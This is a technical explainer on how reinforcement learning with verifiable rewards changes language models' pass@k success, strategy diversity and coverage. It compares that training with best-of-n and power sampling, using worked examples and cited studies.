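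Testing more problems makes a deficit much easier to detect than making more attempts at the same problems. In Yang's simulations, about a million attempts detected DeepScaleR's deficit under the 16,000-token limit 88% of the time when spread over 4,000 problems, but 49% of the time when spread over 1,000. Reliably detecting ProRL's smaller deficit under that limit would take about 8,000 problems.

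A real difference in many-sample success can also come from something other than reasoning. One 1.5B base model failed to finish 78% of its answers, and its SimpleRL-Zoo version scored 38 points higher at 128 attempts. Much of that gain may come from learning to end its answers. On coding problems with a limit of about 2,000 tokens, DeepScaleR and ProRL did worse than their starting model at every number of attempts up to 64. With a limit of about 8,000 tokens, both did better on the first attempt and showed no detectable loss with more attempts.

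### From one success in 100,000 to one in two

A comparison of a base model and a trained model can give different results depending on how many attempts each gets. Suppose training raises the success rate on a problem from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 2. With 256 attempts each, the base model has a 0.3% chance of solving the problem and the trained model is almost certain to solve it, so the comparison would almost always count the problem as newly solved. With a million attempts each, the same two models would both almost certainly solve it, and the comparison would show only sharpening.

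Without a stated number of attempts, calling this sharpening rules out almost nothing. The label is accurate because the base model could already produce the solution, but it would be just as accurate for any solution with a probability above zero.

The label also hides how much training changes in practice. The base model needs 100,000 attempts on average to find a solution, and the trained model needs two. At 16,000 tokens per attempt, the base model uses 1.6 billion tokens per solution and the trained model uses 32,000. Someone also has to identify the correct answer. If a checker wrongly accepts one in 1,000 incorrect answers, it will accept about 100 wrong answers from the base model for every right one. After training, 99.9% of the answers it accepts will be right.

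Such a jump would be unlikely to come from practice on the problem itself. At a success rate of 1 in 100,000, a group of 16 rollouts has only about a 1 in 6,250 chance of containing a success to reinforce. Most of the improvement would have to come from what the model learned on other problems, which is closer to ordinary learning than the word "sharpening" suggests.

The difference is even larger when a task needs several such steps. If a task has ten independent steps, each as hard as this problem, the base model completes it once in 10⁵⁰ attempts and the trained model about once in 1,000. Training only made the model more reliable at steps it could already complete occasionally, but the base model could not have completed the whole task in any practical number of attempts.

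## How rewarding successes moves probability between strategies

If every rollout on a problem fails, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) calls this an optimization dead zone. It covers the problems a model would have to learn to solve to extend its abilities.

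For a problem with success rate p, all G rollouts succeed with probability p^G and all fail with probability (1 − p)^G. Otherwise the group is mixed, with at least one success and one failure:

chance of a mixed group = 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

With groups of 16, the chance falls quickly as the problem gets harder:

| Success rate p | Chance of a mixed group | Average number of groups per mixed group |
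|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 81.5% | 1.2 |
| 0.01 | 14.9% | 6.7 |
| 0.001 | 1.6% | 63 |

At low success rates, the chance of a mixed group is roughly G × p. A problem with a success rate of 0.001 would have to come up about 63 times to produce one mixed group, but each question came up only once or twice in the DeepSeek run. The full formula is symmetric between success and failure, so problems the model nearly always solves rarely produce mixed groups either.

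A lone success among 16 rollouts gets a large advantage, +3.87, but not large enough to make up for its rarity. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (Decugis, O'Brien et al., 2026) shows that without dividing by the standard deviation, the average push on a problem is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the model's success rate on that problem. A problem the model solves half the time then gets 250 times as much push as one it solves once in 1,000 attempts. With groups of 16, dividing by the standard deviation only halves that ratio.

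The dead zone explains why a model rarely learns to solve problems it always fails, but not why it loses the ability to solve others, since a zero update leaves the model unchanged. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) looked for the updates that cause these losses. They gave wrong answers a reward of −1 and did not subtract the group mean, so training on a group of failures still made the sampled wrong answers less likely. When they trained a 7B model only on groups in which all eight rollouts had failed, pass@256 rose above the base model's on two benchmarks. Training only on groups with more successes could lower pass@256, and the declines grew with the number of successes. The losses therefore seem to come from continued training on problems the model can already solve.

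### Strategies that compete for probability

*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026) explains mathematically how training on some problems can harm performance on others. It treats a model as a mixture of solution strategies, which might include setting up equations or writing a short program. The model uses strategy j with probability wⱼ, called the strategy's weight. The weights sum to 1 and are the same for every problem. Each strategy has a fixed chance of solving each problem, and fⱼ is strategy j's average chance over all problems.

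Training multiplies each weight by exp(τfⱼ), where τ measures how far training has gone, and then rescales the weights so that they sum to 1 again:

new wⱼ = wⱼ exp(τfⱼ) / Σᵢ wᵢ exp(τfᵢ)

This operation is an exponential tilt. It exactly describes natural policy gradient, an idealized training method that uses true averages instead of samples. In Liu's numerical checks, GRPO's weights stayed very close to a tilt.

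Suppose strategy A always solves 90% of the problems, strategy B always solves the other 10%, and neither solves anything else. The model starts with equal weight on each strategy. At τ = 5, training has multiplied A's weight by exp(4.5) ≈ 90 and B's by exp(0.5) ≈ 1.65, so after rescaling the weights are 0.982 and 0.018. Pass@1 is 0.9 × 0.982 + 0.1 × 0.018, or about 0.89, up from 0.50. But on a problem that needs B, the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts is 1 − 0.982¹⁶, or about 25%, so pass@16 over all problems has fallen from about 1.00 to about 0.93.

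| τ | Weight on A | Weight on B | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 2 | 83.2% | 16.8% | 76.6% | 99.5% | 100.0% |
| 5 | 98.2% | 1.8% | 88.6% | 92.5% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 99.97% | 0.03% | 90.0% | 90.1% | 90.8% |

B loses probability even though it is the only way to solve some problems, because the problems that favour A outnumber them nine to one. At τ = 5, the starting model already does better than the trained model when each gets four attempts per problem.

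Pass@1 improves mostly early in training, while pass@256 falls mostly late. Chen and colleagues saw the same order when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes through the MATH training set. Between the fifth pass and the last, average pass@1 on two harder test sets rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Over the whole run, the share of training groups with at least seven successes in eight attempts grew from 16% to 64%.

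### The no-free-lunch theorem

Liu's main theorem assumes exclusive specialization, meaning that each strategy can solve some problems that no other strategy can. Under this assumption, every change in the weights that raises pass@1 lowers the success rate on at least one problem. This is because the weights sum to 1, so raising one means lowering another, and the model then does worse on the problems that only the strategy whose weight fell can solve.

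Liu also gives the condition for when a free improvement is impossible, which is true if and only if the problems can be given positive weights that make every strategy's score equal. A strategy's score is the sum of its success rates on the problems, each multiplied by that problem's weight. With nine problems for A and one for B, a weight of 1 on each A problem and 9 on the B problem gives both strategies a score of 9. Moving probability between them leaves the weighted total unchanged, so a gain on one problem requires a loss on another.

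The theorem also holds when strategies sometimes succeed outside their specialty. It is enough that each of M strategies solves some problems with probability at least d, every other strategy solves those problems with probability at most ε, and (M − 1)ε is less than d/2. This condition is still demanding. If each of ten strategies solves its own problems 90% of the time, every other strategy must solve those problems less than 5% of the time.

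Doing worse on one problem does not always make the pass@k curves cross. Liu proves that they must cross under the further assumption that only strategies with below-average success can solve the hardest problems. If a more successful strategy can also solve those problems, the trained model may stay ahead at every k despite doing worse on some easier problem.

### Where the theorem fails

If one strategy is at least as good as every other on every problem, shifting probability to it lowers no problem's success rate. The same can be true of a strong generalist, even if specialists beat it on some problems. In Liu's counterexample, two specialists each always solve one problem, solve the other's problem 90% of the time, and solve a third problem half the time. A generalist solves these three problems 96%, 96% and 100% of the time. A model that uses the specialists 60% and 40% of the time has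 success rates of 96%, 94% and 50%. Switching entirely to the generalist raises average pass@1 from 80% to 97% and lowers none of the three rates.

Losing a strategy also matters less when many others work nearly as well. *Annealed Softmax Greedy in Many-Armed Bayesian Bandits* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) studies a learner that repeatedly chooses among options and increasingly favours those with the best record. The learner performs close to the best achievable rate when many options are near-best, but when only a few are, early bad luck can lead it to settle on a poor one. Overman and Bayati present this only as an analogy to RLVR, but it suggests that narrowing does the most harm on problems with few workable approaches.

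The model also assumes that training can change how often a language model uses a strategy but not how well the strategy works. If a language model learns to make fewer arithmetic errors, or to finish its answers before the tokens run out, it can do better on many problems. Liu's conclusion that reinforcement "cannot widen the reasoning frontier" therefore applies to training that only reweights fixed strategies.

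The theorem does not hold if each problem has its own independent policy. Liu shows that in this case, with exact updates and rewards of 0 or 1, no problem's success rate falls, so the starting model never overtakes the trained one. In the two-strategy example, the model would shift towards A on some problems and towards B on the others. At τ = 5 it would solve each problem 99.3% of the time.

This guarantee holds only when rewards are 0 or 1, because otherwise the average reward on a problem can rise without the success rate rising. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) allows graded rewards, such as partial credit, and constructs a problem on which the starting model gives the best answer at least one time in six. Ordinary policy-gradient training, even with exact gradients, first drives that answer's probability close to zero while the average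 reward keeps rising. Recovery can take exponentially many steps, and a penalty for drifting from the base model does not prevent the collapse. An answer's gain at each step depends on both how common it already is and how good it is, so a common, fairly good answer can crowd out a rarer, better one. Liu's tilt would not do this, because it always multiplies the best answer's probability by the largest factor.

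Sampling can also narrow the range of correct solutions to a single problem. Suppose a model solves a problem with probability p and uses one rare correct approach with probability t. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, calculate the chance that a group is mixed but contains no example of the rare approach:

(1 − t)^G − (p − t)^G − (1 − p)^G

With p = 0.5 and t = 0.01, 49% of groups of 2 are mixed but miss the rare approach, as are 92% of groups of 8, 72% of groups of 32 and 28% of groups of 128. Very small groups are often not mixed, and very large ones usually include the rare approach. At intermediate sizes, training often reinforces the common approaches and takes probability from the rare one, even as the overall success rate rises. In their own runs, groups of 8 gave a higher pass@1 on AIME 2025 than groups of 2 but a lower pass@256. This narrowing need not reduce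 success on the problem being trained on, but another problem may depend on the rare approach.

### Whether real models share strategies between problems

A language model reads the problem before it starts to solve it, so its mixture of strategies can differ between problems. A model that could tell perfectly which problems need strategy B could be trained to favour A on some problems and B on others without any loss. Liu's model would apply if the language model could not tell the problems apart at all. Real models fall somewhere between these extremes. Their policies on different problems cannot be completely independent, because training would then leave success on problems outside the training set unchanged, and tests show that training changes it a great deal.

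Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, express the link between problems mathematically. For a small training step on one solution, the change in the log-probability of another problem's solution is approximately:

learning rate × advantage × K

K is the dot product of the two solutions' gradients, which measures how much the parameter changes that favour one also favour the other. Reinforcing the first solution makes the second more likely if K is positive and less likely if K is negative. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the term negative prompt interference for updates that raise success on one problem and lower it on another. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), which studies how reward exploits spread between problems, found that 13% of the values of this kind it measured in base models were negative.

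Nguyen and colleagues trained models on about 40,000 mathematics problems and tracked the probability the models assigned to correct solutions written by the base model. This probability fell during training, and larger falls went with larger losses in pass@128. That link suggests that some of the decline was harmful, although a decline isn't harmful in itself, since a model may solve the same problem in different words.

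They also describe a case much like the two-strategy example. Qwen2.5-Math models sometimes solve problems by writing code and sometimes by reasoning in ordinary language. Ordinary language was more accurate on the training problems, but code was initially more accurate on Minerva. Training moved the models towards ordinary language on Minerva too. For the 1.5B model, pass@1 on Minerva rose from 16.8% to 24.0%, while pass@256 fell from 70.7% to 65.1%. This does not prove that the switch caused the whole drop in pass@256, but a model that used the best method for each problem would have kept writing code on Minerva.

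Liu's model also explains how problems of equal difficulty can end up with very different success rates. In the example, the A and B problems all start at 50%, but the A problems finish at 98% and the B problems at 2%. Yang found a similar split on the two AIME problems that ProRL's starting model had solved equally often. Yang divided ProRL's attempts at each problem into two halves of 64. ProRL solved one problem 53 times in one half and 52 in the other, and never solved the other problem, so chance does not explain the difference.

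Another of Yang's experiments fits this explanation less well. If the trained model failed only because it chose the wrong strategy at the start, giving it the opening of a correct solution should restore its success. Yang supplied up to 4,096 tokens of the starting model's correct reasoning, but the trained model still failed most of the problems it had stopped solving after training. Training seems to have made the wrong line of reasoning more likely throughout the solution, even after a correct start.

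Liu's theorem guarantees a loss on some problem but sets no minimum size for it, and Yang's collapsed problems were only 2% to 3% of those the starting model could solve. On average, training improved performance on the hard problems. Chen and colleagues also found that some problems the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable early in training, although a larger number of other problems later stopped being solvable. Real models probably distinguish between problems well enough to avoid most of the conflict that exclusive specialization would produce.

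Liu trained no language models, and the paper's limited comparison with real data uses published results for Qwen2.5-7B from *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026). On Omni-MATH, the trained model led by 14.9 points with one attempt and trailed by 0.8 points with 256. A deficit that small, at a single number of attempts, could easily be noise. On MATH500, the trained model did not fall behind at any number of attempts up to 256.

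### Falling entropy

As training moves probability onto fewer strategies, the model's entropy over strategies usually falls. In the two-strategy example, it drops from 1 bit at the start to 0.13 bits at τ = 5 and 0.004 bits at τ = 10. For any starting weights w₀, Liu derives:

rate of change of entropy = −Cov(f, log w₀) − τ Var(f)

The covariance and variance are taken over the current weights. If all strategies start with equal weights, the covariance is zero, and entropy falls as long as the strategies differ in average success. If the most successful strategies start with low weights, entropy rises first. For example, a model that starts with 10% on A and 90% on B becomes more varied until the two weights are equal, and then less varied.

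When a model trains on sampled attempts, a drop in diversity can lead to further drops. Verma describes how reinforcing successful attempts concentrates probability on them, so the model tries fewer alternatives and finds fewer new kinds of success, and the next updates reinforce an even narrower set. Researchers call the end point entropy collapse. The rollouts in a group become so alike that they tend to succeed or fail together, which leaves fewer groups with both successes and failures to learn from.

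*SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) traced this cycle in models that had first been trained on worked examples. Extending this initial training from 1 pass to 5.8 cut entropy from 0.227 to 0.120 nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits), and the later collapse under GRPO was more severe in models that had more initial training. The paper concludes that these models produced correct solutions less often but mostly kept the ability to produce them.

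Decugis and colleagues varied the balance between rewarding successes and penalizing failures. Extra weight on successes made entropy collapse, while extra weight on failures raised it. In their 7B model, correct solutions had more similar internal representations than failed ones, so rewarding successes alone kept pushing the model in the same few directions. Penalizing a failed attempt lowers its probability without directing the freed probability to any particular answer.

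But higher entropy doesn't always mean more varied solutions. In the runs by Decugis and colleagues, higher entropy was accompanied by less varied output. Liu gives an example in which entropy over strategies falls from 2.77 to 2.14 while entropy over tokens rises from 6.85 to 7.27, because the model uses fewer strategies but words each one in more ways. In ProRL, too, tokens became more varied while final answers became less varied.

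Preventing entropy from falling can also make training fail. *Diagnosing and Stabilizing RLVR Training through Entropy Dynamics* (2026) tested filters that discard updates according to their effect on entropy. When the filter removed more of the updates that lower entropy, entropy grew faster and the model's reward collapsed after about 150 steps.

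## Reinforcement learning as best-of-n sampling built into the model

Best-of-n makes a model more reliable without training it. For each new question, the model makes several attempts and a verifier picks a correct one. RLVR does this searching during training, so that a single attempt succeeds more often afterwards. Researchers call this amortization, since on this view the search during training replaces a separate search at every use.

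### Attempts needed for each nine

With a perfect verifier, the success rate of best-of-n is simply pass@n, or 1 − (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to a target reliability r gives the number of attempts needed:

n = ln(1 − r) / ln(1 − p)

| Success rate p | Attempts for 90% | Attempts for 99% | Attempts for 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 7 | 13 | 20 |
| 0.01 | 230 | 459 | 688 |
| 0.0001 | 23,025 | 46,050 | 69,075 |

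Each extra nine of reliability adds the same number of attempts, about 6.5 at p = 0.3 and 229 at p = 0.01. For small p the number is roughly 2.3/p. These extra attempts are needed only in unlucky cases. A system that draws attempts one at a time and stops at the first success needs about 1/p attempts on average, or 3.3 at p = 0.3 and 100 at p = 0.01, however many nines it aims for.

The formula gives the right number of attempts only if the verifier never accepts a wrong answer. It also applies to only one problem at a time. Suppose a model has an average success rate of 30% because it solves one problem 59% of the time and another 1% of the time. Thirteen attempts almost always solve the first problem but solve the second only 12% of the time. The average is then 56%, not the 99% that the formula gives for a single problem with a 30% success rate.

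### How far a reliable model is from its base

Another way to measure the cost of reliability is to ask how much the model's distribution over answers has to change. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = average of ln(new probability / base probability), taken over answers from the new distribution

The KL divergence between two distributions is zero if they are identical. Researchers long used the formula ln n − (n − 1)/n to calculate the divergence between best-of-n sampling and the original model. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that this is only an upper bound. In their example, a model gives a good or a bad answer with equal probability. The formula grows without limit as n increases, but the true divergence never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69 nats.

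With right-or-wrong rewards, the exact divergence for best-of-n at reliability r is:

r ln(r/p) + (1 − r) ln((1 − r)/(1 − p))

At p = 0.01, the minimum KL divergence from the base model is 3.82 nats for 90% reliability, 4.50 for 99%, 4.59 for 99.9% and 4.61 for certainty. The number of attempts needed rises without limit as r approaches 1, but the distribution hardly changes beyond 99%, because almost all of the probability has already moved to correct answers.

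Removing every wrong answer from the base model's distribution, while keeping the correct ones in their original proportions, produces a model that is always correct. Each correct answer becomes 1/p times as likely, where p is the base model's probability of answering correctly, so the filtered model's KL divergence from the base model is ln(1/p). Wu and colleagues prove that no always-correct model can be closer to the base model. Any other always-correct model has a divergence of ln(1/p) plus its own divergence from the filtered model. For example, if a base model has ten equally likely correct solutions and p = 0.3, keeping all ten gives a divergence of 1.20 nats, while keeping only one gives 3.51.

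*Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) proposes the filtered model as the ideal target for training. It argues that the optimal model under RLVR with a penalty for drifting from the base model approaches this target as the penalty shrinks towards zero. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that with no penalty, every model that is always correct earns the same reward. A model that keeps ten solutions then scores the same as one that keeps a single solution, which allows the loss of variety seen in practice.

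For a single problem, best-of-n sampling and ideal training with a drift penalty produce the same distribution of answers if they reach the same success rate, because each multiplies the probability of every correct answer by one factor and that of every wrong answer by another. The two differ across problems. A penalty weak enough to raise the success rate on one problem from 0.3 to 0.99 would also raise the rate on a harder problem from 0.01 to 0.70. Best-of-n needs 13 attempts to achieve the same gain on the first problem, but 13 attempts would raise the rate on the second only to 0.12.

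Even if the base model solves a problem only once in a million attempts, a model that always solves it can diverge from the base model by only 13.8 nats. Over a 1,000-token answer, that is 0.014 nats per token, so the two models can look almost the same token by token. The reliable model can still be hard to find, because the average number of attempts before the first success grows with 1/p, where p is the base model's success rate, while the divergence grows only with the logarithm of 1/p. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) shows that good coverage, meaning enough probability on good answers in the base model, is necessary and sufficient for best-of-n to work.

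### Training a model on its own best answers

Some methods build best-of-n into the model. In *BOND*, Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind trained models so that a single answer would follow the same distribution as the best of n answers. They scored answers by quality instead of checking whether they were right or wrong, and tested the method on summarization and on Google's Gemma models. They aimed to get the quality of best-of-n without generating n answers each time the model is used.

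One round of this training can make a model at most as good as best-of-n from the original, but repeated rounds can go further, as *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) explains. With a perfect verifier and perfect imitation, the gains compound. If a model starts at p = 0.01 and each round imitates the best of 16 attempts, its success rate is 15% after one round, 92% after two and nearly 100% after three. Two rounds match best-of-256 from the original model, and three match best-of-4,096. This compounding is the strongest reason to expect training to take less compute than a single huge search. However, perfect imitation is a demanding assumption in the first round, when 85% of groups of 16 attempts contain no success.

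A model trained to succeed on one attempt may not be the best model for sampling several answers and picking the best. *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models* (2024) trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on the best of 16 of its own answers to MATH problems. This improved its best-of-n accuracy, but training the model specifically for best-of-n sampling improved it more. Training for best-of-n teaches a model to mix its best answers with more varied ones.

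Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, studied a version with no outside verifier. The model scores its own answers, for instance by the probability it gives to each complete one, and then trains on those with the highest scores. No new information enters the model, so any improvement must come from knowledge that ordinary sampling fails to bring out. Improvement is possible because scoring an answer is easy, while finding the highest-scoring one can be extremely hard. They use the term "sharpening mechanism" for the tendency of a model's most confident answers to be its best.

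In tests of seven models on six tasks, choosing the most probable of 50 sampled answers often beat greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token at each step. Training on answers chosen this way also improved the models, so at least part of the search can be built into the model. The number of samples required grows with 1/q, where q is the probability the base model gives to its most likely answer. Best-of-n scales similarly, needing about 1/p attempts to find a success when each attempt succeeds with probability p.

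Their theory also includes a threshold above which the search is unnecessary. Once a model gives more than half of its probability to one complete answer, greedy decoding always returns that answer. If the answer is correct, a success rate just above 50% under random sampling becomes 100% under greedy decoding. Long answers rarely reach this threshold because small differences in wording divide the probability among many texts.

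### Matching trained models by sampling alone

If RLVR mostly sharpens the base model, a good enough method of sampling from the base model should match RLVR's results. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) tested this with power sampling, which aims to draw each complete answer with probability proportional to its original probability raised to the fourth power. An answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely.

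Power sampling differs from lowering the temperature, which sharpens the distribution one token at a time without accounting for the tokens that follow. Suppose a model can produce three complete answers, one that opens with A and has probability 0.4, and two that open with B and have probability 0.3 each. Power sampling picks A 61% of the time, because the likeliest complete answer opens with A. Sampling at the equivalent temperature of 0.25 picks A only 16% of the time, because B is the likelier opening, with a total probability of 0.6.

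Karan and Du's sampler writes an answer in blocks of 192 tokens. After each block it picks a random earlier position, rewrites the text from there, and keeps or rejects the new version according to how likely the base model finds both versions. It does this ten times per block. The comparison for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with GRPO training on MATH problems, came out as follows (all figures are percentages):

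| Method | MATH500 | Programming (HumanEval) | Science questions (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| Power sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| After GRPO | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |

On MATH500, power sampling recovered 87% of the gain from training without using training data or a verifier, while low temperature alone recovered 67%. Power sampling also kept the variety that training lost, and with many attempts it solved about as many problems as the base model. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) reproduced the main result and found that power sampling adds less to a model already trained with GRPO, as expected if training had already done much of the same sharpening.

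Power sampling seems to work simply by keeping the most likely text. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, found that practical samplers in effect do just this and never reach their target distribution. On MATH500 with Qwen2.5-7B, a faster power sampler scored 70.6%, while a plain search that wrote 16 answers in parallel and repeatedly copied the four most likely drafts scored 70.0%. When Talwar and colleagues trained the model to match the target distribution more closely, it collapsed into very short answers, because short texts tend to have higher probabilities. Power sampling is therefore close to best-of-n with the model's own confidence in place of a verifier.

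A model's confidence is a much poorer guide to correctness on hard problems. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, compared power sampling with RLVR on newer Qwen3 base models. On MATH500, power sampling raised the 4B model's score from 71.1% to 73.5%, while RLVR raised it to 84.4%. On the 2024 AIME, power sampling left the score at about 10%, while RLVR raised it to 23%. Across two model sizes and two years of AIME problems, the RLVR-trained models scored roughly 5 to 14 points higher than the base models with power sampling. Power sampling's small gain on MATH500 is partly due to a stronger baseline, since Zhang and colleagues sampled the base model at a temperature of 0.6. The AIME results are harder to attribute to the baseline, and they suggest that the verifier supplies information about which answers are right that the base model's own probabilities lack.

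Much of what training adds affects only a few choices in each answer. Zhang and colleagues had the 4B base model write AIME solutions, but substituted the trained model's top-ranked token wherever it differed from the base model's. This changed about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain in pass@1. Just forcing the base model to open with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, recovered 35% of the gain.

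### How much of the search training captures

If training fully built best-of-256 into a model, the trained model's pass@1 would equal the base model's pass@256. Yue and colleagues call the difference between these two scores the sampling efficiency gap. On their held-out olympiad problems, it was between 41 and 45 points for all six training algorithms they compared. Their longest GRPO run, of 450 steps, closed part of the original gap on each set of problems:

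| Problems | Base pass@1 | Base pass@256 | Trained pass@1 | Remaining gap | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad, used in training | 9.9% | 67.2% | 42.5% | 24.7 points | 57% |
| Olympiad, held out | 10.2% | 69.1% | 28.3% | 40.8 points | 31% |
| MATH500 | 34.5% | 96.2% | 76.3% | 19.9 points | 68% |

The conversion of occasional success into reliable success is far from complete, even on problems the model practised. The target is somewhat too high because it includes lucky guesses, but these are unlikely to explain a 40-point gap. The gap on held-out problems also hardly shrank in the last 150 steps.

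In the same table, first-try success also rose on problems the model never trained on, by 18 points on the held-out olympiad problems and 42 points on MATH500. With best-of-n, solving one problem doesn't help with the next, so the search has to be repeated each time. Best-of-n also needs a verifier for every problem, whereas a trained model needs one only during training. An agent that answers customers can therefore benefit from training on checkable tasks even if nobody can check its replies automatically.

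One advantage of best-of-n is that extra attempts with a perfect verifier can never lower the success rate on any problem, whereas training sometimes does.

### Costs over many uses

Suppose training raises the success rate on a type of problem from 0.01 to 0.3. The trained model still needs best-of-n to reach 99% reliability, but with 13 attempts instead of 459, or 446 fewer per question. Yue and colleagues' training run used about 460,000 attempts, which this reduction would offset after about 1,000 questions. Offsetting DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts would take about 12,000 questions. If the system stops at the first success, the reduction is only about 96 attempts per question, and offsetting the two training runs would take about 4,800 and 56,000 questions.

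These estimates favour training somewhat because they leave out the compute used to update the model and assume that answers stay the same length. In Zhang and colleagues' AIME tests, answers averaged 6,504 tokens for the trained 4B model and 3,248 for the base model. Doubling the length matters little when training replaces hundreds of attempts with a few, but it would cancel the saving if training only replaced two attempts with one.

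Power sampling needs no training, but in Karan and Du's MATH500 test it generated about 8.8 times as many tokens per answer as ordinary sampling. They estimate that answering a set of questions this way takes about as much compute as generating the attempts for one pass of GRPO training over a set of the same size, with eight rollouts per question. For a few hundred hard questions with a good verifier, searching with the base model will probably take less compute than training. For a model that answers the same kinds of questions every day, even a large training run can soon work out to less compute per answer.

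## Pretraining coverage as a ceiling on what training can reach

RLVR reinforces only solutions that the model samples, so what a model learned in pretraining limits what RLVR can achieve. The evidence indicates that a model needs the component skills and an occasional success on some training problems, but it need not already be able to solve every problem that it will solve later. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) makes a stronger claim than the evidence supports, that no amount of later training can bring out a capability the model never acquired in pretraining.

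### The coverage profile

In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen and colleagues measure coverage, the probability a model gives to good solutions, against a reference distribution π that represents good answers. For a prompt x and an answer y, π(y | x) is the probability that the reference gives that answer, and π̂(y | x) is the probability that the model does. The coverage profile at N is:

Cov_N = probability that π(y | x) / π̂(y | x) ≥ N

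The probability is over prompts and over answers drawn from the reference. Cov_N is the share of the reference's answers that the model gives at most 1/N as often as the reference does. It measures missing coverage, so lower is better. If the reference gives an answer 20% of the time and the model gives it 0.1% of the time, the reference gives it 200 times as often, so the answer counts as missing at N = 100 but not at N = 1,000.

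If each problem has a single correct answer and the reference always gives it, the ratio is 1/p, where p is the model's success rate. Cov_N is then the share of problems with a success rate of 1/N or less. Conversely, Cover@τ counts the problems a model solves at least a fraction τ of the time.

Chen and colleagues prove that good coverage is sufficient for best-of-n to come close to the reference's success rate. For any M with Cov_M of at most one half, and any small ε, the success rate of best-of-n is at most Cov_M + ε below the reference's if n is at least 2M ln(1/ε). For example, if Cov_100 is 5% and ε is 1%, 922 attempts are enough to bring the model within 6 percentage points of the reference.

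Their proof that coverage is necessary is weaker. For any model, reference and n of at least 2, there is some task on which best-of-n falls short by at least half of Cov_2n. Poor coverage thus guarantees that best-of-n fails on some task, but perhaps not on the one a developer cares about. The model may succeed there with answers the reference rarely gives. The theorem also applies only to best-of-n, and Chen and colleagues say the minimum conditions for reinforcement learning are unknown.

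### Why lower loss can mean worse coverage

Pretraining minimizes prediction loss, the average of −ln(probability) over the text the model has to predict. An average can improve while the worst cases deteriorate, and coverage depends on the worst cases. Suppose two models face 100 problems with one correct answer each:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 0.1 on all 100 problems | 0.9 on 80 problems, 0.00002 on 20 |
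| Loss | 2.30 | 2.25 |
| Cov_100 | 0% | 20% |
| pass@1 | 10% | 72% |
| pass@100 | practically 100% | 80% |

Model B has a slightly lower loss and a much higher pass@1, but model A is probably the better starting point for RLVR. With 16 rollouts per problem, 81.5% of model A's groups on every problem are mixed, meaning they contain both correct and incorrect answers, compared with only about 0.03% on model B's 20 hard problems.

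Chen and colleagues produced this effect in a small model trained to find paths through graphs. In 90% of the examples the correct path followed one rule, and in the other 10% it followed the opposite rule. Working out which rule applied was too hard for the model. Partway through training it covered both kinds of graph about equally well. After that its loss kept falling while its coverage got worse, because it improved on the common kind by losing coverage of the rarer kind.

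In an idealized version with two possible answers, a model that picks each rule half the time has a loss of 0.69 and succeeds 99.6% of the time with best-of-8. A model that picks the common rule 90% of the time has a lower loss, 0.33, but succeeds 95.7% of the time. Strategies compete in much the same way under RLVR, but a reward for correct answers keeps pushing the model towards the common rule past the 90/10 split, where prediction training would stop.

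This is a failure of loss as a measure more than of pretraining. The main theorem in *The Coverage Principle* is that next-token prediction tends to produce good coverage, and does so faster than it reduces loss. When Chen and colleagues lengthened the paths, the model's divergence from the data grew in proportion to the length, while its coverage stayed about the same. They suggest choosing the checkpoint for reinforcement learning with a tournament. It compares the probabilities that checkpoints assign to held-out examples, and favours the checkpoint that rivals least often beat by a factor of N or more.

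### Whether the limit applies to reinforcement learning itself

*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) proves a similar limit for reinforcement learning in a simplified setting, where training changes only the model's final layer and each prompt has one correct answer. If the base model gives the correct answer with probability α, the number of answers the verifier must check grows roughly with 1/α. If the base model is no better than random guessing, that number can grow as k^L, where k is the number of possible tokens and L is the length of the answer. With 10 possible tokens and 20-token answers, that is 10²⁰. If the verifier also checks after each token whether the answer is right so far, the growth falls to k × L, or 200 in this example. The lower bound describes the worst case, so ordinary mathematics problems may be easier.

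Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, tested the limit by rewarding models for producing one particular film quotation. The reward was all-or-nothing, apart from a penalty for length:

| Model | Produced the quotation before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% |
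| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% |

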